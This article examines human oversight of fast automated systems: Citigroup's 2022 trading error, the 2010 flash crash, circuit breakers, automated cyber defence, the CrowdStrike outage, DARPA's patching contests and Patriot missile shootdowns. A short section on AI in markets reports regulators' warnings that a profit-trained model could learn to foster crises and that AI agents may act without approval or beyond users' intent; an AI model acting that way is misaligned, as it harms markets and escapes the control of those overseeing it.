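One screen should have shown the mistake, but a price feed was unavailable and the system used a price of minus one instead, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator. The screen therefore displayed the order's value as minus 58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on without checking other fields, which showed the correct total.

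In Citigroup's system, a hard block stopped an order and the trader could not override it, while a soft block produced a warning that the trader could dismiss. At 8:56 a.m. a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, with the first 18 visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates the soundness of banks, counts 65 hard blocks among them. The trader overrode all the soft blocks together. A second pop-up gave the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

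This is what happened to the $444 billion:

| Outcome | Orders affected | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The soft blocks stopped nothing. The trader was in the loop and approved the order twice, under no pressure from competitors or time. A warning works only if someone reads it, and a list of 711 warnings discourages reading. The warning about the basket's total value might have helped most, but it showed only that the value was unavailable because market data were missing.

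The hard blocks worked but were badly chosen. They applied to each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion. The intended sale averaged about $166,000 per stock, so an order could be 12,000 times too large and still pass. The London desk had no hard limit on the whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. In 2022 that limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped the London order completely.

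Citigroup's trading system also suspended orders in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, staff raised this limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years.

People were also on the loop, but they did not help. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and eight minutes before the error it had handed over to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not act on them. As the market fell, its staff telephoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the suspension alerts, sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after it ended.

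The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a position that made no sense. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. By then a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it nearly £62 million.

The loss could have been far larger if the algorithm had been faster. The trader had chosen one that spread the sale over the rest of the day, so in almost 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. The slow pace gave the trader time to find the mistake.

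Citigroup added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets within two weeks, cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and returned the price limit to 5%. Soft limits are still useful because a bank sometimes has a good reason to place an unusual order, and a hard limit low enough to catch every mistake would stop many legitimate trades. But a soft limit should not be the last check on an order that could move markets across a continent. The European regulation is stricter about exceptions than Citigroup's pop-up was, because it requires the risk department to verify a blocked order and a designated person to authorise it before the firm can send it.

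### The crash of 6 May 2010

A limit on one firm cannot prevent trouble caused by many firms reacting to each other. The best-known example is the crash of 6 May 2010, which the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, described in a joint report that September.

Markets were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's algorithm was programmed to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. An earlier sale of the same size, partly controlled by people, had taken more than five hours.

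High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and then sold them, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. But the high volume did not mean that many buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-speed traders traded over 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, as it does when waiting orders would push the price too far. Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange, told the Senate that trading reopened at 1056.75 and that the price rose to 1097 in the next three minutes.

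CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME is not a neutral judge of its own software, but the timing supports its account. The investment company's algorithm was still selling as prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on the end of its sale. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause was useful mainly because it gave computers ample time to submit new orders before the next trade.

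The worst disruption in individual shares came later. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether the data were reliable and whether to resume. This was a sensible fallback state for each firm, but with so many buyers gone at once, some sell orders met only "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers post when they do not expect to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. San Francisco's stopped robotaxis caused a similar problem, because each stop was reasonable but too many happened at once.

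In 2015, after the joint report, US authorities identified another possible cause when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house near London, with misleading others about demand by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He did this on the day of the crash and later pleaded guilty, though economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

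Regulators responded by limiting how far the price of a single share can move before trading pauses. The *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan* page from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, says the SEC approved the arrangement in May 2012. The plan prevents trades outside a band around each share's recent price. FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains that the middle of the band is the average price over the previous five minutes, so the band follows gradual price changes.

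The LULD Plan website gives the example of a $25 share with a band from $23.75 to $26.25, or 5% either way. Trades outside the band are blocked, which rules out a sale at one cent. If sellers lower their price to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". Normal trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

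Connault's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* traces market-wide trading halts to 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. The industry adopted the halts the next year. Under the present rules, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the market closes for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes.

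These levels are public. On 12 March 2020, People's Pundit Daily (2020) listed them as 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10, and the index reached the first level that morning.

The pauses also differ in who can use them. Only software can respond within five seconds. Five minutes gives a trader time to check for news about a company, and 15 minutes gives a bank's managers time to confer and decide how much risk to take. A 15-minute market-wide halt therefore brings people back into decisions they had delegated.

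### Do pauses calm a market?

The usual argument for a pause is that prices sometimes fall because buyers are briefly missing, not because anyone has learned that companies are worth less. A pause lets buyers return. The 2010 futures pause fits this account well.

March 2020 was a harder test because the pandemic gave investors a real reason to sell. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records four halts in US markets that month. The World Federation of Exchanges studied trading around the halts and found that, on average, selling pressure eased and returns stabilised afterwards. This is encouraging, but the federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, and nobody can observe how trading would have gone without them.

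The main argument against pauses is the "magnet effect". Investors who fear a pause may sell early to avoid getting stuck, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the pause. WFE found the opposite in March 2020, when traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

The finance professor Hui Chen is more sceptical. Speaking to MIT Sloan, he questioned whether it was "necessary to pause the market so frequently" during a major shock to the economy. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, which he co-wrote, compares two model markets that are identical except that one has a circuit breaker. Prices are generally lower in the market with the breaker, even before it halts, because investors pay less for shares they may be unable to sell. The comparison isolates the breaker's effect more cleanly than real data can, but whether the result applies to real markets depends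 on how well the model's investors resemble real ones.

The strongest evidence that a badly designed circuit breaker can do harm comes from China. On 4 January 2016, it introduced a breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds that afternoon. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the market opening, then reached 7% soon after trading resumed, which closed the market before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, saying that it had done more harm than good and mentioning a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as the index nears a threshold.

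Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the thresholds were too close together. Once the market had fallen 5%, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had good reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. The American levels are six and seven points apart, and a 7% fall there is much rarer than a 5% fall was in China.

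Pauses in single shares can also spread confusion. According to SEC staff, there were 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares, but that is difficult when some of the shares have stopped trading. Several funds fell much further than the shares they held.

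The evidence favours pauses that are rare and widely spaced, and that interrupt a shortage of buyers rather than a reaction to news. But a computer that measures only the price cannot distinguish between the two.

### Slowing the race

None of these controls ends the race for speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed to end it with frequent batch auctions, in which exchanges would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

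Suppose a dealer offers a share at $100.02 when news makes it worth $100.10. In today's continuous market, the dealer tries to cancel while ten fast firms try to buy. If all eleven are equally quick, the dealer loses the race ten times out of eleven, and each loss costs eight cents a share. Dealers cover these losses by quoting everyone slightly worse prices. In a batch auction, the dealer can usually cancel in time. If not, the ten firms have to bid against each other, which pushes the price towards $100.10 and leaves little to gain from arriving first.

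A firm that is faster by *d* benefits only if the news arrives in the last *d* of an interval of length *T*, so its advantage matters in a fraction *d*/*T* of cases. With an advantage of 0.1 milliseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, that is one case in a thousand, so few firms would spend $300 million on a cable to gain that advantage.

Batch auctions every tenth of a second would still leave far too little time for a person to approve an order, but they would improve safety by giving software time to check orders properly. At present, a check that takes 50 millionths of a second can make a firm lose a race to trade, which tempts firms to keep checks to a minimum. In a batch auction, that delay would almost never matter. Limits would still be needed, since Knight's router could have sent bad orders to 27,000 successive auctions during its 45-minute malfunction.

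Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that the races cost investors only about 0.0042% of the value traded, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade, but roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Traders also dislike waiting without knowing the price they will get, especially if they are buying in one market to offset a sale in another. If only one exchange adopts auctions, it may therefore lose business to rivals that trade continuously. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to make speed worthless. In 2020, Taiwan replaced its auctions with continuous trading to match other large markets. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs very short auctions, but alongside continuous trading.

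These are serious obstacles for an exchange acting alone, but much weaker arguments against a rule that covers all exchanges. The case for slowing the market is stronger than its limited adoption suggests.

### AI models and the existing limits

Regulators have begun to ask whether these controls will suit trading systems that learn. In a March 2025 consultation report, the International Organization of Securities Commissions listed algorithmic trading among the common uses of AI in capital markets. It also warned that firms relying on the same few models and suppliers could behave alike.

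The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025) that similar models might sell at the same time and deepen a market fall. It also warned that a model trained to make money could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, without anyone intending it.

FINRA's oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. It warns that they may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. It suggests that firms consider where a person should approve an agent's actions, track what agents do, and restrict what they can do.

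Restrictions are likely to be the more dependable of these measures. Human approval is practical for an agent that proposes a few trades a day, but Citigroup's trader approved a $196 billion order with one click. A hard limit works the same way whether a person, a simple program or a learning model produced the order. But such limits do not address the Bank of England's main worry, because a hundred similar models could together cause a crash while each stayed within its own limits. Of the controls described here, only price bands and market-wide halts would act against such a crash.

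## Cyber defence that acts before an analyst can

On 25 January 2003, shortly before 05:30 UTC, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) called Slammer began moving across the Internet. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, the number grows about 130-fold in a minute, which is roughly the time an analyst might need to read one alert. Infections by an earlier worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes and would have grown by about 2% in a minute.

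Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers, or at least 75,000, within ten minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). It had no code for stealing or destroying data, but its traffic overloaded networks. Cash machines failed, airlines cancelled flights, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals.

Administrators responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many had set their network equipment to block Slammer's traffic. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every computer it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could contain a worm this fast.

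Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a type of traffic that few essential services needed. If it had used the same type as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. An automatic defence would have had seconds to choose between blocking the traffic and letting the worm spread, unless somebody had decided in advance which harm was worse.

People had a few minutes to respond once the worm was loose, but administrators had already had months to prevent the outbreak by installing a patch. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released the patch before the flaw became public.

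### How fast intruders move now

Most intruders are slower than Slammer because they have to explore a network after getting into the first computer. The time they take to move from that computer to another is called the breakout time. Defenders have that long to confine the intrusion to one machine.

Government agencies say that AI is shortening the time defenders have to respond. Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026) reports a 30 November alert from CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency. CISA said that AI attack tools have let intruders work faster and against more organisations at once, though their methods and the flaws they exploit have not changed. CircleID's *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks* describes similar advice from the FBI. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*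 (2026) reports that in June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years".

Security companies offer more specific figures. Microsoft says that AI has cut the time an attack takes after the first break-in to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). Trellix's technology chief said defenders must detect threats within 15 minutes (The Jerusalem Post, *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn*). Both companies sell security products and benefit when customers feel rushed, so their figures warrant more caution than the agencies' account of the trend.

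Suppose an intruder needs 15 minutes to reach a second computer. An analyst who opens the alert after 10 minutes and investigates for 20 finishes 15 minutes too late. If software disconnects the first computer within seconds, the analyst can spend all morning investigating, much as a trading halt gives people time to think.

### From an alert to an isolated computer

Automated response starts with a sensor, a program that records events on a computer, such as programs starting or files changing. Falcon, the sensor made by the security company CrowdStrike, combines these events into patterns of behaviour and compares them with known signs of attack (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024). A login at 3 a.m. may mean little by itself, but it looks more suspicious if the same account then copies thousands of files.

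The security software turns this evidence into a confidence score. A score of 90 out of 100 means a 90% chance of an attack only if somebody has checked past alerts with that score and found that about nine in ten were real.

If the score is high enough, the software can isolate the computer, which cuts all its network connections except the one that analysts use to examine and release it. If the evidence points to a stolen password, the software can disable the account and end any open sessions. It can also have a firewall block traffic to or from a particular address.

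An analyst then reviews the case and either reverses the action or investigates further. The analyst is officially on the loop, but the first action is usually over before they see the alert, so their real control comes from the settings. Falcon's customers, for example, choose whether it only reports suspicious activity or also blocks it.

### Deciding which actions may run alone

Whether to let software act without asking depends on how likely the alert is to be real and what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *W* the extra harm from waiting for an analyst if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting immediately is better on average when

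*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *W*)

Suppose wrongly isolating an office laptop costs a hospital group $200 in lost work, while leaving an intruder on it until an analyst is free costs $20,000. The software should then isolate the laptop if the chance of a real attack is above about 1%. For the server that holds patient records, a wrong isolation and a late response might each cost $500,000, which raises the threshold to 50%.

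The group might turn this reasoning into rules like these:

| Action | Result of a false alarm | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | One person stops work for an hour | Automatic |
| Disable an ordinary account | One person has to phone the help desk | Automatic |
| Block an outside address | A supplier may lose its connection | Automatic, but expires after an hour |
| Disable an administrator's account | Staff may be unable to undo other mistakes | A person approves |
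| Isolate the patient-record server | Wards lose access to records | A person approves |
| Delete suspicious files | The loss may be permanent | A person approves |

An action that is easy to reverse has a low *C*, so isolating a laptop is a better candidate for automation than deleting its files. But requiring approval for the server can be risky, since at 3 a.m. it may mean that nobody acts until morning. The group therefore also needs someone on call.

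### Why a good detector isolates healthy computers

Suppose the hospital group has 50,000 computers and intruders have compromised 10 of them, which would be a bad day. The detector catches 99% of compromised computers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of healthy ones each day. It therefore flags

*10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 compromised computers*

*49,990 × 0.001 ≈ 50 healthy computers*

Five out of six computers the system isolates are healthy, even though it correctly leaves 99.9% of healthy computers connected, because healthy computers far outnumber compromised ones. On a day with no intrusion, every computer it isolates is healthy.

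At the costs above, 50 wrongly isolated laptops cost $10,000 a day, while isolating one compromised laptop saves $20,000. The automatic rule therefore still pays for itself if the detector catches at least one compromised laptop every two days. But an alert has only about a 17% chance of being real, which is below the 50% threshold for isolating the patient-record server, so the same detector should not be allowed to isolate that server.

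Having people approve every isolation would have drawbacks too. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 60 alerts a day would take 15 hours, and analysts who see five false alarms for every real one may stop looking closely. Requiring a second, independent sign of attack could cut the false alarms from 50 to 5, but the detector would then miss more intrusions.

The example also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over time, but they can arrive together because thousands of computers run the same programs. If a routine update to one of those programs looks like an attack, the detector may within minutes isolate every computer that runs it. The group could cap the number of automatic isolations per hour, much as European rules require trading firms to cap how often an algorithm repeats a strategy. But a real worm would also reach the cap, which would then block the automatic isolation of other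 infected computers.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the code in stages, first on its own computers and then to customers who had volunteered to get them early. Other customers could stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the detection rules, which the company called Rapid Response Content, went to every customer at once. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2024) that CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these a day.

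Meyers (2024) said in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that CrowdStrike was built on a military principle that the defender should observe, decide and act faster than the adversary.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, each of which the sensor would compare with a value from the computer. But the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The company's tests missed the mismatch because they put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard in that field and worked normally.

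On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked updates before release approved the rule because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error like this crashes the whole computer instead of one program. Meyers told the hearing that Falcon needs to run there to monitor everything that happens on a computer and to stop intruders from switching it off.

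CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but over 100 times as many as Moore and colleagues counted for Slammer. The outage disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres, among others.

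The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update. Many of the others were stuck in what Computer Weekly calls a boot loop, repeatedly crashing as they started up, and could not stay online long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) suggested trying again with a wired connection, which starts faster than wi-fi. If that failed, somebody had to repair the computer by hand, and might need a recovery key if its disk was encrypted. Mike Ezell, a congressman from Mississippi, said that in rural areas it could have taken days to get the right person to the machine.

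CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike's override did not take effect on many computers for days because it relied on a connection that the fault had cut.

At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Green, asked whether AI or a person had decided to launch the update. Meyers replied that AI had not made the decision and that the release was part of a standard process. People had approved that process for routine use, but its checks contained the same mistake they were supposed to catch.

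### What staged release changed

CrowdStrike now treats detection rules more like code. Each update goes first to the company's own computers, then to customers who chose early access, then to everyone else. Staff watch for problems at each stage before continuing, and can withdraw the update. Customers can also delay updates further or refuse them. Meyers said CrowdStrike cannot overrule that choice, even for an urgent threat.

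If the first group of customers had contained 1% of the affected computers, the July update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. A test on CrowdStrike's own Windows computers would probably have caught the fault before it reached any customer. Releasing updates in stages works well against this kind of fault because a crash is immediate and obvious. It is less useful when a rule fails to detect an attack, which nobody may notice for months.

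The disadvantage is that customers who wait have older information about threats. With three one-hour waits, the last customers get every new rule three hours late. That could matter during a fast attack, but the July update was meant to gather data on possible new techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It was not a response to a fast attack, so a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm.

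A sensor may have to block an attack within seconds, but people can usually take longer to change its rules, since the existing ones keep working in the meantime. CrowdStrike had been treating both as equally urgent. It might still be right to skip a release stage in a real emergency, but CrowdStrike was updating its rules 10 to 12 times a day, and it is unlikely that all of those updates were emergencies.

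### DARPA's contests

Isolating a computer does not repair the flaw that let the intruder in. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two contests to test whether machines can find and repair flaws without human help.

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It chose seven finalists from over 100 teams and ran their systems on a network with no outside connection. For more than eight hours, the systems looked for flaws in programs written for the contest, repaired their own copies and tested their opponents' defences. DARPA (2016) reports that the systems had to find and patch flaws within seconds. The company ForAllSecure won $2 million with its system, Mayhem.

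Repairing every flaw was not always the best strategy, because the organisers also checked that a patched program still worked and measured how much the patch slowed it down. Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might leave the flawed version in place unless an attack seemed likely. Brumley, who runs ForAllSecure, describes this as making better decisions than the opponents. An organisation makes the same comparison of *W* and *C* before isolating a server.

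Mayhem then competed against human teams and finished last of 15, although it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days.

The second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025 and used real open-source software, into which the organisers had inserted 63 flaws. The seven finalists' systems, which used large language models, ran for about 143 hours. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, later counted 25 of these,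 12 of them patched.

The result depended heavily on reliability. Zhang and colleagues found that the second- and third-placed systems were competitive early on but then nearly stopped scoring, probably because one very large program had filled their disks. An engineer could have fixed that quickly if the rules had allowed it. Zurier (2016) reports in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* that Mayhem also crashed more than halfway through the 2016 final, but its lead was large enough for it to win anyway.

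### Who checks the patches

Even the two highest-placed teams in 2025 got about 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler AI coding agents on the same flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, human experts rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave it the wrong colours at the edges. Others cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without fixing its cause.

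These agents used models from 2025, and newer models are much better. Zhang and colleagues point to the "striking performance" of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other 2026 systems at finding and repairing flaws. The error rates are therefore out of date, but the patches still need checking. One agent's 57 patches cost $222 to produce and took a person-week to review, or about 40 minutes each. If a newer model gets 95% of its patches right, somebody still has to find the other 5%, unless the automatic tests also improve.

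The organisers worked with outside specialists to privately report the real flaws found in the contest to the software's maintainers. The maintainers decide whether to accept a patch, so a person still approves permanent changes to the code, at least in these projects. Zhang and colleagues say that open-source projects still need to work out how to get from an AI system's discovery to an accepted patch, and need time to adapt.

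As the number of patches grows, organisations may be tempted to drop that review. The case for dropping it is stronger for temporary measures such as isolating a laptop, which an analyst can undo in minutes. A faulty patch in a widely used program may reach millions of computers, and a temporary block can often keep intruders away from the flaw while a maintainer spends 40 minutes checking the patch.

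## Missile defence in automatic mode and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Since 1980, the US Navy has had a gun that can find and shoot at a target by itself. It is mainly meant to stop missiles that fly just above the sea, which a ship's radar cannot detect until they are close.

### How long a ship has

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile. A radar at height *h* can see the surface out to a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Air bends radio waves slightly downwards, so engineers use a radius a third larger than the true one. With *h* in metres, the distance in kilometres is then about 4.12 × √*h*. A missile above the surface comes into view sooner, and the same formula gives the extra distance. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile 5 metres above the waves, the total is

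*4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometres*

A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers about 28 kilometres in roughly 90 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes about 33 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of this time. Suppose they want to hit the missile 10 kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 800 metres per second. The interceptor needs 12.5 seconds to get there. The faster missile reaches that point 21 seconds after it comes into view, so the crew has less than 9 seconds to recognise it, decide and fire. With the slower missile, they have about 47 seconds.

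If the interceptor misses, the ship still has its gun. A gun effective over the last 1.5 kilometres would have 5 seconds to stop the slower missile and less than 2 to stop the faster one. A person who took 1.5 seconds to approve the shot would use up most of the time available against the faster missile.

Navies can gain time to respond by placing the radar higher. Doubling its height adds about 8 kilometres of detection range, or 9 seconds against the faster missile. A radar aircraft at 7,000 metres can detect the same missile more than 340 kilometres away, which gives several minutes, but the aircraft has to be in the air with its radar working.

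### What the crew leaves to the machine

The Navy's Phalanx gun has six barrels and its own radar, and fires 75 rounds a second. The first version worked completely by itself, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), but the Navy later connected many of the guns to ships' wider combat systems. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes one such system that either recommends a shot to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires.

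Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, uses a powerful radar and longer-range missiles. The Army's Patriot does a similar job on land. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare their settings, which come down to these:

| Who identifies the threat | Who fires | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew | The crew | Manual | Manual |
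| The system | The crew | Auto SM | Semi-automatic |
| The system | The system, unless the crew stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic |

The crew switches on an automatic mode, limits it with rules about a target's position, speed, course and identification signals, and can stop an engagement that has begun. Patriot's maker, Raytheon, calls this ability to intervene a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, but a person who can only stop the machine is on the loop rather than in it.

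Leaving the automatic mode off can also be fatal. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had not activated its Phalanx gun, and 37 sailors died. Military Machine's *Phalanx CIWS* says the Navy then required ships in combat zones to keep the gun in automatic mode.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners or friendly jets to hit by mistake. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that he and others found Patriot's rules could not reliably handle ambiguous aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little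 time for a person to manage each step. The Army was pleased with the results and kept using it.

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units to stop ballistic missiles. The units could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi missiles, of which eight were clear successes and one was a probable success. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

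In March, a Patriot unit classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that automatically replies to a coded radio signal, but a missing reply may mean either that the aircraft is hostile or that the equipment is faulty. The board found that this identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

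After that, commanders wanted another check before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made them ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

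The interceptor had no missile to hit. As it neared the predicted spot, it switched on its own radar seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and probably did not know they were shooting at an aircraft.

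Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. If Hawley is right, that cannot describe the F/A-18 shootdown. In his account, commanders had in effect put a person back in the loop, but the officer who gave the approval did not realise he was giving it.

The number of friendly flights made such mistakes likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile, and the board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations and one in a million led the system to fire by mistake, it would fire at two friendly aircraft and nine missiles. Two of its eleven targets would be friendly, as they were in 2003. In an attack by 900 missiles, the same two errors would be two of 902 targets. The board concluded that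 Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

### Watching a system that is usually right

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, then in charge of Army air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists had been studying this kind of boredom since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. A Patriot shift lasts much longer than Mackworth's two-hour test, and the event the crew is waiting for may never come.

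A second problem is that people check an automatic system less when its reliability stays constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, compared with about 82% when its reliability kept changing.

People may also follow a machine's advice when better evidence is in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that they knew were accurate. Some students also had a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events with only the gauges. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed it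 about 65% of the time.

Soldiers have more at stake than students in a laboratory, and more training, but the training in 2003 made the problem worse. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced it after 1991, relied on rote drills, and told crews to trust the system without question. It was also sending less experienced crews. Hawley had described these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an officer on the Army's investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

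Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control. He also doubts that any amount of training would make people reliable supervisors of a system this fast. Laboratory evidence supports him on vigilance, but it does not show that better crews would have made no difference.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

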